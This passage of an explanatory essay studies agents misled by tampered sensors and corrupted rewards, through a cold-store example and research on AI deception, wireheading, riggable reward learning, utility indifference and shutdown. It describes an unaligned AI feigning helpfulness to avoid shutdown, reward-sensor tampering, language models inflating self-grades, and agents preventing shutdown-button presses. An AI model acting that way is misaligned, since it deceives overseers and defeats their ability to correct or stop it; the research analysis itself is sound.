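The proof still works without many of its other details if the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. Roughly, this means that if the agent supposes it will later give a claim a probability of 0.9, it must now give the claim a probability of 0.9 on that supposition. A program that plans to rewire the gauge and erase its record does not meet this condition. It expects to become almost certain that the room is cold, but on that supposition it now gives a probability of 0 to the room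 being cold at that later time.

Good's theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its acts. It can fail in evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state of the world even when the act cannot affect it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. The experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Now suppose the experimenter offers a free look inside before the choice, and the predictions are just as accurate for agents who accept. The evidential agent refuses, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque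 box is empty.

Even when all the conditions hold, the expected gain is calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so it may differ from the actual gain. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson recognized this difference in two related arguments published in 1931. In one, as Torsell explains, she assumes that a bettor's probabilities match the frequencies of events, and concludes that a better-informed bettor will actually gain at least as much as a less-informed one. In the other, she drops that assumption and concludes only that the better-informed bettor's expected gains will be at least as large.

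The trusting program expects a free gauge reading to raise its utility from 0.8 to 0.909. If contractors feed a fraction f of gauges, its average utility is actually 0.909 − 0.209f. Once f exceeds about 0.52, the program would do better to ignore the gauge and always call the repairer.

### Checks that cannot help

Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence has no negative value, but its value can be zero however much of it there is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the history so far. Two states, s and s′, are indistinguishable if every policy π gives every history h the same probability in both:

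$$P(h \mid s, \pi) = P(h \mid s', \pi)$$

When evidence is equally likely in two states, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. If the gauge is the program's only instrument and someone feeds it a permanent signal, the program can't distinguish a cold room from a warm one. The ratio of their probabilities stays at 7 to 3, which is why the cautious program's estimate returns to 0.7.

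The condition covers every policy because an agent can sometimes tell two states apart by acting. Suppose the program holds a warm lamp next to the gauge, without heating the rest of the room. A gauge that receives the true signal will read "warm" with probability 0.9, while one that is fed a false signal will still read "cold". If the program does this after twenty "cold" readings and the gauge reads "warm", it can be almost certain that the room is cold. If the gauge still reads "cold", the program's estimate of the probability that the room is cold drops from 0.85 to 0.73. But a contractor who watches the program could let the true signal through whenever the lamp is on. The gauge could then pass the test and still give false readings about the room when the lamp is off.

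Extra instruments help only to the extent that they can fail independently. A second screen that copies the gauge always shows the same reading, so it leaves the estimate after one "cold" reading at 8/9. Suppose the program has five gauges, each with its own sensor, but all five send their readings through one controller, which a contractor feeds with probability 0.2. If all five read "cold", the estimate is 0.905, the same as after five readings from one gauge. If the five gauges were wired separately, each with an independent 0.2 probability of interference, the estimate would be 0.999.

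That last figure assumes the five gauges are independent. A contractor who can tamper with one gauge may be able to tamper with all five, in which case the true figure is much closer to 0.905.

### Formal definitions of deception

A contractor who wants to mislead the program has to influence its decisions, and game theory offers a way to describe that influence without looking inside either party's mind. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, represent a game as a diagram of facts, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each player observes. They consider a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the policies of the others, and define three incentives for a signaller S dealing with a target T:

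- S has an incentive to influence T's decision if there is some policy that would not be a best response for S and that would make T decide differently, whichever best response T then chose.
- S has an incentive to signal a fact V to T if it has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none if T observed V.
- S has an incentive to deceive T about V if it has an incentive to signal V, and T decides differently from how it would if it observed V.

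In the paper's main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. A human decides whether to shut it down. If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human would shut it down whenever it didn't help. At equilibrium, an unaligned AI therefore helps too, and the human never shuts it down. The human would shut down an unaligned AI if they could tell it was unaligned, so it has an incentive to deceive them.

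Ward and colleagues prove from these definitions that if T observes V whenever it makes a decision, nobody has an incentive to signal V to T, and so nobody has an incentive to deceive T about V. An incentive to influence T is an incentive to signal V only if it would disappear once T could observe V. If T already observes V, adding that observation changes nothing, so the incentive cannot disappear.

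This result is often easy to misapply because it requires the agent to observe V itself. The cold-store program observes the gauge's reading, not the room's temperature, so the result guarantees only that the program isn't deceived about the reading. A designer who draws an arrow straight from the temperature to the program's decision has assumed that the gauge works.

A second theorem is that if S affects the utility of the target, T, only through T's decision, then T does best when S signals the truth. The reasoning resembles Good's, since a target that knows V can still act as if it did not. The theorem would not cover a contractor who spent the money meant for cooling on a device for faking readings, because the missing cooling would affect the owner's food directly.

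The 2022 definition counts some surprising cases as deception. In one, an AI earns its reward by stating the location of a diamond in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. Everything it states is accurate, but it has an incentive to deceive the human because the human would have decided differently with a plain answer. In another, an AI withholds an intelligence report that it has not read. The paper defends the broad definition as a high standard for safety-critical systems, but acknowledges that a narrower one would describe behaviour more precisely.

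*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the narrower definition of deception. S deceives T about a claim if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the claim and it is false, and S does not believe it. An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false. By this test, the cautious program believes that the room is cold after one "cold" reading, because it does not call the repairer, and it stops believing this at the 34th reading.

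Ward and colleagues' narrower definition of deception excludes honest mistakes. For example, a submarine might send the true location of a minefield in a message that noise then corrupts, or a tennis umpire who is right 99 per cent of the time might sincerely call a ball in when it was out. Both mislead the person who relies on them without deceiving that person under this definition. A stuck gauge would not count as a deceiver either, though it leaves the program just as wrong as a deceptive contractor does.

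A target can also reason perfectly and still form a false belief. In a war game from the same paper, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and its opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. At one equilibrium, the signaller defends its position whether it is strong or weak, and the opponent never attacks. Not attacking is the opponent's best choice given what it can see, but the opponent is wrong about the signaller whenever the signaller is weak.

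### Unbiased by its own model, biased in fact

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect its own estimates to be too high. If the cautious program expected its next estimate to be higher on average, it should already have raised its current one.

That guarantee holds only if the model is correct. If contractors really feed 20 per cent of gauges, the trusting program's estimate of 0.957 after a "cold" reading is too high by 0.068 on average. If the true figure were 50 per cent, the cautious program would still estimate 89 per cent after a "cold" reading, but only 81 per cent of the rooms with that reading would be cold. To discover its error, either program would have to compare its estimates with the actual temperature in a good number of rooms, because rechecking its calculations would not reveal it.

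Estimates can also mislead an agent when nobody has tampered with anything and each estimate is correct on average. An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, because an option is more likely to rank highest when it is overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example of the problem. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

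The proof needs only two comparisons. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Write $\tilde{v}$ for an estimate and v for a true value. Then

$$\tilde{v}_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde{v}_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde{v}_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last expression is the error in the estimate for one fixed option, and this error averages zero. The disappointment on the left must therefore average zero or more.

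Suppose the cold-store program compares ten cooling plans that would all achieve 0.80, and its estimates have a standard error of 0.05. If it chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.88 on average. The program will therefore overestimate how well it is doing, even though every sensor works and its estimates aren't biased for or against any particular plan.

The curse is weaker when some options are clearly better than others, since the agent is then more likely to choose the best one because of its merits than because of an error in its estimate. It is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. If a faulty assumption raises all ten estimates by the same amount, the ranking of the plans does not change. So although a shared source of error makes it nearly useless to check one gauge against another, it makes a comparison between plans less likely to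 favour one whose estimate is too high by chance.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose the true values of such plans vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors in the program's estimates have the same standard deviation. The program should then move each estimate halfway back to 0.80, so that a plan estimated at 0.90 counts as 0.85. If it chooses plans by these adjusted estimates, their true values will no longer fall short of the estimates on average.

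The remedy works because it adjusts the estimates so that, among plans with the same estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The original estimates average out to the truth only for any given plan, which isn't enough for an agent that chooses a plan after seeing them. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior probabilities would come from. An agent with the wrong prior will adjust by the wrong amount, and the result will again look unbiased under its own model.

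### When to stop checking

An agent might go on collecting evidence forever if doing so uses up nothing it values and the evidence never has negative value. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes such an agent. In the version given by *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, an AI's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it could be mistaken, so it always gains more by becoming surer than by doing nothing. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which the AI would turn more and more of the world's resources into equipment for its goal, to everyone else's detriment.

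Suppose the agent scores 1 if there are at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the probability it assigns to having failed, and d the chance that another round of checking would find and correct a failure. Its expected score is 1 − ε if it stops and 1 − ε(1 − d) if it checks again, so another round adds εd. If ε is one in a billion and d is one in a thousand, the gain is one trillionth. An agent with no penalty for checking would still prefer to check again, because the gain is greater than zero.

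An agent may keep checking for errors even when it cannot tell some states apart. If no possible check could reveal the remaining errors, d would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to continue. But a powerful agent would rarely be certain that no such check exists, and even a small chance that a better instrument would help gives it a reason to build one.

The most straightforward answer is to count the utility that checking uses up. If each round uses c, the agent should stop once εd falls below c and a longer series of checks would not gain more than it uses. People stop checking for much the same reason, since time spent recounting paperclips can't be spent on anything else. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* adds that people accept answers that are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, and argues that machines would have to do the same. Another replies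 that a designer could still give a machine a single utility function to maximise. Bostrom is warning about such a design, and his argument applies only if the designer has left harm to other people out of the function.

A deadline can also help. If the goal is for the room to be cold at six o'clock, nothing the program does at seven can raise its utility. Telling it to cool the room as soon as possible would not help in this way, because it could cool the room first and then check forever. Even with a deadline, the program knows the time only from a clock, which has a tiny chance of being fast. Almost any penalty for checking would outweigh that chance, but without a penalty the program would keep checking after the clock reads six.

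Another proposal is to let the agent stop once it reaches a set level of confidence. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests letting it stop when it is "89 to 95% certain" and limiting its computing time, space and energy. A second commenter replies that Bostrom considers very similar suggestions and concludes that constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

A designer can use a confidence threshold as the agent's goal or as a rule for when to stop. If the goal is to be 95 per cent sure, the agent's utility depends on its beliefs, and false confidence counts as success. If the threshold only decides when the agent stops, its utility still depends on the actual state of the room, and false confidence does not increase it.

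With a correct model, a stopping threshold gives real protection. By a standard result in probability theory, an agent that starts with probability p and is in fact in a warm room will at some point reach confidence t with a probability of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-t}{t}$$

however long it goes on checking. With p = 0.7, the limit is about 12 per cent for a threshold of 0.95, and about 2 per cent for a threshold of 0.99. The cautious program also has some protection against a permanent "cold" signal in particular. Its confidence peaks at 0.912 when every reading is "cold", so a gauge of that kind can never get it to stop at 0.95.

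The protection fails against a deceiver that the model leaves out. A contractor who knows how the program works can feed it three "cold" readings and one "warm". The program concludes that the gauge is accurate, reaches a probability of 0.991 and stops checking, so the contractor no longer has to keep up the deception. An agent that keeps making occasional checks is harder to fool. If it has a 10 per cent chance of inspecting the room each morning, a contractor who leaves the room warm has about a 12 per cent chance of going undetected for twenty mornings.

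The designer could add this trick to the program's model. Suppose the program assigns a 20 per cent chance that the contractor has made the gauge perfectly imitate an honest one in a cold room, whatever the real temperature. Even if the readings rule out an honest gauge in a warm room, the program's confidence that the room is cold can never rise above 0.70 divided by 0.76, or about 0.92. A program that must reach the 0.95 threshold before stopping would therefore watch the gauge forever.

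A program that weighs costs does not get stuck in this way. At a confidence of 0.92, a perfect inspection is worth about 0.063. If the inspection costs 0.05, the program will inspect the room and call the repairer if the room is warm. If the inspection costs 0.07, the program will do neither, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the food is spoiling.

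## Does a deceived agent's optimisation stay aligned?

An agent's goal is aligned with its owner's if both rank the possible states of the world in the same order. Its effect is aligned if its actions move the world up that ranking. A false belief about success leaves the goal unchanged but can misalign the effect. For example, a program that stops checking and lets the food spoil may still have the goal of keeping the room cold, and Levine's delivery drone put a pizza on a highway although its goal was harmless.

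### What a false success leads to

The mildest harm is that the agent stops too early. Suppose the cold-store program must cool the room from 12 degrees to 3, but the gauge sticks at "cold" when the room reaches 8. The program stops cooling and turns to other work. The room is left 5 degrees warmer than the owner wanted, though still cooler than it would have been without the program.

An agent that thinks a job is done also moves on to the next one. The program might switch the compressor off to save power, cancel an order for ice and tell a driver to deliver the meat. These actions are sensible if the room is cold, but if it is warm they can leave the owner worse off than having no program at all. A more capable program can do more damage because of one false reading.

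Someone who controls the gauge can also steer the program. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar store is cold with probability 0.7 and a repair costs 0.2. The trusting program, which never considers tampering, leaves the room alone after a "cold" reading and calls the repairer after a "warm" one. Its average utility then depends on who chooses the reading:

| What the gauge shows | What the program does | Average utility |
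|---|---|---|
| An honest reading, with the usual errors | Repairs most of the warm rooms | 0.91 |
| Always "warm" | Repairs every room | 0.80 |
| Always "cold" | Repairs none | 0.70 |
| The opposite of the truth | Repairs the cold rooms and leaves the warm ones | 0.56 |

The program has the same goal and the same decision rule in every row. A contractor who earns a fee for each repair would choose "warm", and one who pays the electricity bill would choose "cold". The reversed gauge does the most harm. The program would average 0.80 without any gauge, but with the reversed one, its skill at acting on evidence lowers that by 0.24, to 0.56. It would estimate its own average at about 0.85.

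### Is a failing optimiser still an optimiser?

Researchers disagree about whether to call the program in the bottom row an optimiser. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it. A building site with its builders qualifies, because the builders will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

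Flint applies the definition of an optimising system to the whole system, including whatever is being optimised. A cold store with a working gauge meets the definition. If someone props the door open, the gauge reads "warm", the compressor starts and the room cools again. If the gauge sticks at "cold", opening the door leaves the room warm, so the store and its program are no longer an optimising system for cold rooms. They aren't one for "cold" readings either, because nothing would return the needle to "cold" if it moved. Flint excludes a bottle cap on similar grounds, because it keeps water in the bottle but does nothing to bring spilt water back.

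If a contractor instead restores the false signal whenever a technician removes it, the contractor, gauge and program together return to a warm room with a "cold" reading after each disturbance. By Flint's definition, they form an optimising system with the contractor's target. Flint also points out that flipping a sign in a robot's code could make the robot push a ball to the top of a valley instead of the bottom. A reversed gauge has a similar effect without any change to the code.

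On the structural view, agency depends instead on how the program works internally. If the program represents possible states, assigns them utilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility, it is an agent wherever it runs. This holds even where it can't observe what its utilities depend on, or where an opponent undoes everything it achieves. Such a program usually optimises successfully, but a hostile environment is an exception.

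Neither view is generally accepted, and *Defining optimization*, a note by the research group Dovetail, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. One difficulty is that anyone can call an outcome the target after it happens. By that standard, the deceived program was optimising for spoiled meat, but any program would count as optimising for whatever resulted. Flint avoids this problem by asking what happens after a disturbance, and the structural view avoids it by reading the goal from the program.

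The dispute is partly about a word, but the two descriptions are useful for different predictions. The owner can use the behavioural one to predict what will happen to the meat, and the structural one to predict that the program will start cooling the room as soon as someone fits a good gauge. The structural description therefore helps the owner decide whether to replace the gauge or the program. Flint can reply that every basin has an edge and that a false gauge puts the system outside it. But he says that a system beyond its edge "dies", which seems too strong for a program that only needs a new part.

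### An offer of the truth

The trusting program's goal is a cold room, while a second program's goal is "cold" readings. If they run in identical stores with gauges that always read "cold", both leave the room alone, report that the store is cold, and would call the repairer if the reading changed. An owner could read their logs for a year without finding a difference, although the trusting program is deceived and the second has achieved its goal.

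We can distinguish a program whose goal is a cold room from one whose goal is "cold" readings by whether it would give something up to learn the true temperature or restore an accurate sensor. The reason comes from earlier work on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues, who draw decision problems as diagrams with arrows for cause and effect. If every path from an observation to the agent's utility passes through the agent's actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. This holds for the first program, because a reading affects its utility only through what the program does next, but not for the second, where an arrow runs directly from the reading to utility.

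Suppose the contractor feeds the gauge a permanent "cold" signal with probability 0.2, and the owner offers to swap it for one that certainly hasn't been tampered with. Each program takes one reading per morning in a new store, and the values below are that program's own estimates.

| Program | Value with the old gauge | Value with the honest gauge | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a cold room and allows for tampering | 0.867 | 0.909 | Would pay up to 0.042 a morning |
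| Wants a cold room and assumes an honest gauge | 0.909 | 0.909 | Would pay nothing |
| Wants "cold" readings and allows for tampering | 0.756 | 0.695 | Would pay up to 0.061 to keep the old gauge |

The middle row shows a serious limitation of the test. The trusting program rejects the offer for the same reason it undervalued inspections, so a single refusal doesn't show that an agent values only readings. Telling the agent about the tampering and then repeating the offer is more informative. A program whose goal is a cold room should raise its bid from nothing to 0.042, while one whose goal is "cold" readings should value keeping the old gauge even more.

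An agent may also refuse because it couldn't use the information, as in the earlier case where no repairer was available. It may accept for reasons unrelated to the room. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less reason to falsify an observation it also needs for planning, so a program that wants "cold" readings might maintain its sensors for another task. A knowledge-seeker would accept just to learn something. An agent that recognises the test could accept to look trustworthy.

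The test also doesn't pick out an agent whose goal is to be confident. Suppose a program's utility is 1 if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the room is cold, and it is now 89 per cent sure. Without an inspection, its best option is to call the repairer and be certain, which gives it a utility of 0.8. With a perfect inspection first, its expected utility is 0.978. The inspection is therefore worth 0.178 to this program, about twice what it is worth to the program whose goal is a cold room. The owner would have to offer JGWeissman's option A, a false reassurance that the agent will later forget having chosen, to tell the two programs apart.

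An agent that wants the truth can also do harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

### When the reward itself may be false

In all of this the program already knew its goal. An agent that has to learn its goal from rewards is in a worse position, because a false reward can mislead it about what would count as success. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state s a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

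$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The corruption function, like Everitt and Hutter's delusion function, returns 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. The same notation covers software bugs, badly chosen scoring rules and deliberate tampering.

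They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its actual environment. The worst-case regret, Reg(π), is the largest regret that policy π could suffer in any environment the agent might be in. Their no-free-lunch theorem says that if every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible, every policy π satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

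No policy can therefore have less than half the regret of the worst policy. Whether the robot stays in the shower or bakes cakes, the reward for what it is doing may be false, and it cannot tell from its observations which reward is false.

An agent can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward and has no wish to inflate it. Everitt and colleagues show this for some environments in which only a limited number of states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can always leave a state or stay there. With 25 states and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average regret can be 0.96 per step. The agent comes to regard a particular observed value as the best sign of a high true reward, but it may find that value in a corrupt state and lack the data it would need to notice that it has been misled.

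### Cross-checked feedback

The difficulty arises because the agent learns about each state's reward only while in that state. If a corrupt state exaggerates its reward, the agent never receives evidence that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent can learn about one state's reward while in another.

Suppose the robot knows that at most one of two rooms is corrupt. With ordinary rewards, it observes 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. Both observations may be correct, but the kitchen observation could be false, in which case both rooms are worth 0, or the shower observation could be false, in which case both are worth 1. With decoupled feedback, the robot gets values for both rooms while in each room, and both times it observes 0 for the shower and 1 for the kitchen. These values must be correct, because they could be wrong only if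 both rooms were corrupt.

Their theorem generalises this. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that a corrupt state can falsify any information the agent receives there. If the agent can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, its average regret falls to zero in the long run. This is because a safe state gives correct information, and at most q of the more than 2q states can give false information, so the majority are correct. A laboratory where people carefully evaluate situations from elsewhere could serve as a safe state. Stories about human values could supply many independent sources. Watching what a person does is less reliable, since it mostly provides information about states that the person can reach from the present one.

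The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. This assumption fits a faulty sensor, but not a contractor who bribes everyone to praise the same warm store or a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

When cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilising, or choosing at random among the states whose observed reward passes a threshold. They tested this on a grid where several tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The quantilising agent observed about the same reward and, with the threshold at 0.8, averaged a true reward of 0.77, though this varied greatly between runs. Its advantage depends on good states outnumbering corrupt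 ones.

A later paper, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks and had them grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, the average grade for news summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models still graded themselves but an external score was the reward, they had no incentive to inflate their grades but remained quite overconfident, with a gap of about 0.55. With the external score, the gap was near zero or negative for arithmetic and for judging film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

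### The consistency rule

The agents of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues need richer data than a reward signal. Everitt and Hutter had earlier tried to protect an agent that has only a reward signal by restricting its actions. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent assumes that there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

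An agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about its true goal can still have an incentive to rig its sensor. Suppose a chess agent can reach either a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost one. It assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. It can also rig its sensor to show 1. If it loses and the sensor shows 1, only the second hypothesis fits, so it becomes certain that losing is worth 1. It therefore scores this plan at 1, above the neutral position's 0, so it loses on purpose and rigs the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that this kind of agent always values actions exactly as an ordinary reward agent does.

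Their remedy compares two sets of beliefs the agent already has. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability, given what it believes about the true utility function, that s really is worth r. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to and for every reward,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Take a chess agent that has no idea which positions are wins and can receive −1, 0 or 1. If it rigs the sensor, its beliefs about the resulting position are as follows:

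| Reward | Probability that the sensor will show it | Probability that the position is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The columns differ, so the rule forbids the action. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find the agent's beliefs about its sensors in its code. Under the rule, the agent can expect to learn from a reward but cannot choose what the reward will teach it. The reward then drops out of its calculation, and the value of an action becomes

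$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where C(u) is the probability the agent gives to utility function u before it acts. The agent in the first example now scores losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and prefers the neutral position.

The proof covers one action followed by one reward. It assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor becomes inaccurate only if the agent deliberately causes it. They acknowledge that the agent could still corrupt its own sensor by accident and that someone else could tamper with its reward.

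That last exception matters a great deal. Suppose the chess agent plays honestly and loses, and an outsider changes its reward from −1 to 1. The agent did not expect this, so the rule was satisfied. The hypothesis that losing is bad implied a reward of −1 with certainty. A single false reward therefore reduces its probability to zero, and no later reward can raise it again. The agent will now try to lose every game, whereas a false gauge reading would have misled the program about only one morning.

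### Learning processes that an agent can push

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later examined what happens when an agent learns its goal over many steps while also pursuing it. In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is riggable. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because 9 is still more than 1.

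A riggable agent may also refuse to learn. The researchers trained a simple agent on a small grid where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent could predict this, but it stayed evenly divided between the two goals as long as it asked neither parent. It therefore didn't ask and went for the money, which earned it an apparent reward of 4.9 and a true reward of −0.1. If an owner offered this agent the truth about its goal, it would avoid the answer even if getting it took little effort.

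Everitt and Hutter's rule keeps the agent's average belief about its goal the same whatever it does. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if it meets a similar condition, and they show that this is not always enough to stop an agent from manipulating its goal. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward rule so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The example is consistent with Everitt and Hutter's theorem, which concerns a single action and a true goal that the agent can't change.

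The stronger condition is that facts outside the agent's control determine the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a process that meets this condition uninfluenceable. An instruction to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now is riggable, because the agent can write in the envelope itself. The agent can't rig an instruction to maximise the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. It can still forge a message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

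This method is less flexible because designers have to settle a lot in advance. A process that people can correct while it is running is almost certainly riggable. Everitt and colleagues add, in their work on reward tampering, that an agent following such a counterfactual instruction may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it in the imagined case. The method also protects the goal only from the agent, so an outsider can still mislead the agent by forging evidence about what the owner would have written.

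### Acting as if something could not happen

Designers sometimes want an agent to act on a false premise. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it behaved as though the detonator could never work.

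One way to get this behaviour is to keep the agent ignorant. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists this among several proposals: an agent that cannot learn about the possibility of shutdown won't resist it. Indifference methods leave the agent's beliefs true and change its reward instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call the result "effective disbelief". Let $I_Z$ be 1 if the event Z happens and 0 if it doesn't, and replace the agent's reward R with

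$$R' = I_Z\, c + (1 - I_Z)\, R$$

where c is any constant. The expected value of an action is then

$$P(Z)\, c + (1 - P(Z))\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{not } Z, a]$$

If the agent cannot affect the probability of Z, its action changes only the last factor, which is the reward it would expect if Z were impossible. It therefore chooses the same action as an agent that believed Z was impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to betting on a coin. Someone who is sure of tails will bet on it at any odds, and so will someone who knows the coin is fair but whose payoff is fixed if it lands heads.

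The main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks one guest in a hundred and penalises the robot for a mistake. Since each drink sold earns a reward of 1, the robot gives everyone a wristband, for an expected reward of 0.99 per guest. Sorting guests honestly would earn about 0.50. The designers can instead count the robot's reward only for guests whom a human checks. The robot still predicts that checks are rare, but it now acts as though every guest will be checked. Giving a wristband to a guest who looks too young then has an expected reward of −1/3, while refusing has a reward of 0, so the robot refuses.

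The owner of a cold store could use the same trick by rewarding the program only on mornings with an inspection. The program would then cool the room as carefully as if an inspector came every day. But the method fails if the program can influence the inspector's visits, because it would try to bring about whichever kind of morning gave more reward. It also fails if the program can find out when nobody is coming, because every action would be worth the same to it on those mornings, so it would have no reason to cool the room.

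A related method is meant to make an agent accept a change of goal, such as a command to shut down. The agent gets a one-off bonus at the change, equal to the value it expected under the old goal minus the value it expects under the new one, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. The balance has to be exact. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about the act of interfering. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the balance as nearly impossible to strike and proposes giving the agent a duty not to interfere,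 which in effect drops that assumption.

Other objections concern problems that indifference doesn't solve. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that one simple version does not reliably remove an agent's incentive to avoid the shutdown button or to become an agent without one. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their bonus is unstable, because an agent would see no loss in deleting it. A reference article also called *Utility indifference* reports that researchers now think one version is flawed because the bonus puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined utility functions for a shutdown button and found none that demonstrably met all its requirements, which include that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press and that it pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it builds.

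Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers must calculate these rewards with the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. Suppose the trusting program has just seen a false "cold" reading from a gauge that always reads "cold", and expects 0.96 from carrying on. Its owner knows that such stores average 0.70 and sets the reward for shutting down at 0.70. The owner's figure is correct, but the program would still have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because it expects more from carrying on.

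## What can an agent's report of success show?

If a program honestly reports that a room is cold, its owner learns that the program believes the room is cold. How much the owner learns about the room itself depends on how the program formed that belief.

### From the room to the message

A true report normally depends on three links. The room has to produce accurate evidence, the evidence has to lead the program to a correct belief, and the program has to state that belief. The first link breaks when the gauge sticks at "cold" in a warm room. The second breaks when the gauge correctly reads "warm" but the program confuses it with the reading from a neighbouring store. The third breaks when the program believes the room is warm and reports that it is cold.

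An agent's false report can be dishonest only if it differs from what the agent believes. A program that believes a wrong reading from a stuck gauge and passes it on misleads its owner without being dishonest. Even when the report and the belief differ, the cause can be innocent, such as a software fault that garbles the message.

Honesty therefore limits how wrong a report can be, but the limit depends on the evidence. Suppose the program reports after one reading in the unfamiliar store from earlier, which is cold with probability 0.7. The table shows how confident the owner should be after receiving the message "the room is cold".

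| How the program reports | The gauge | Probability that the room is cold |
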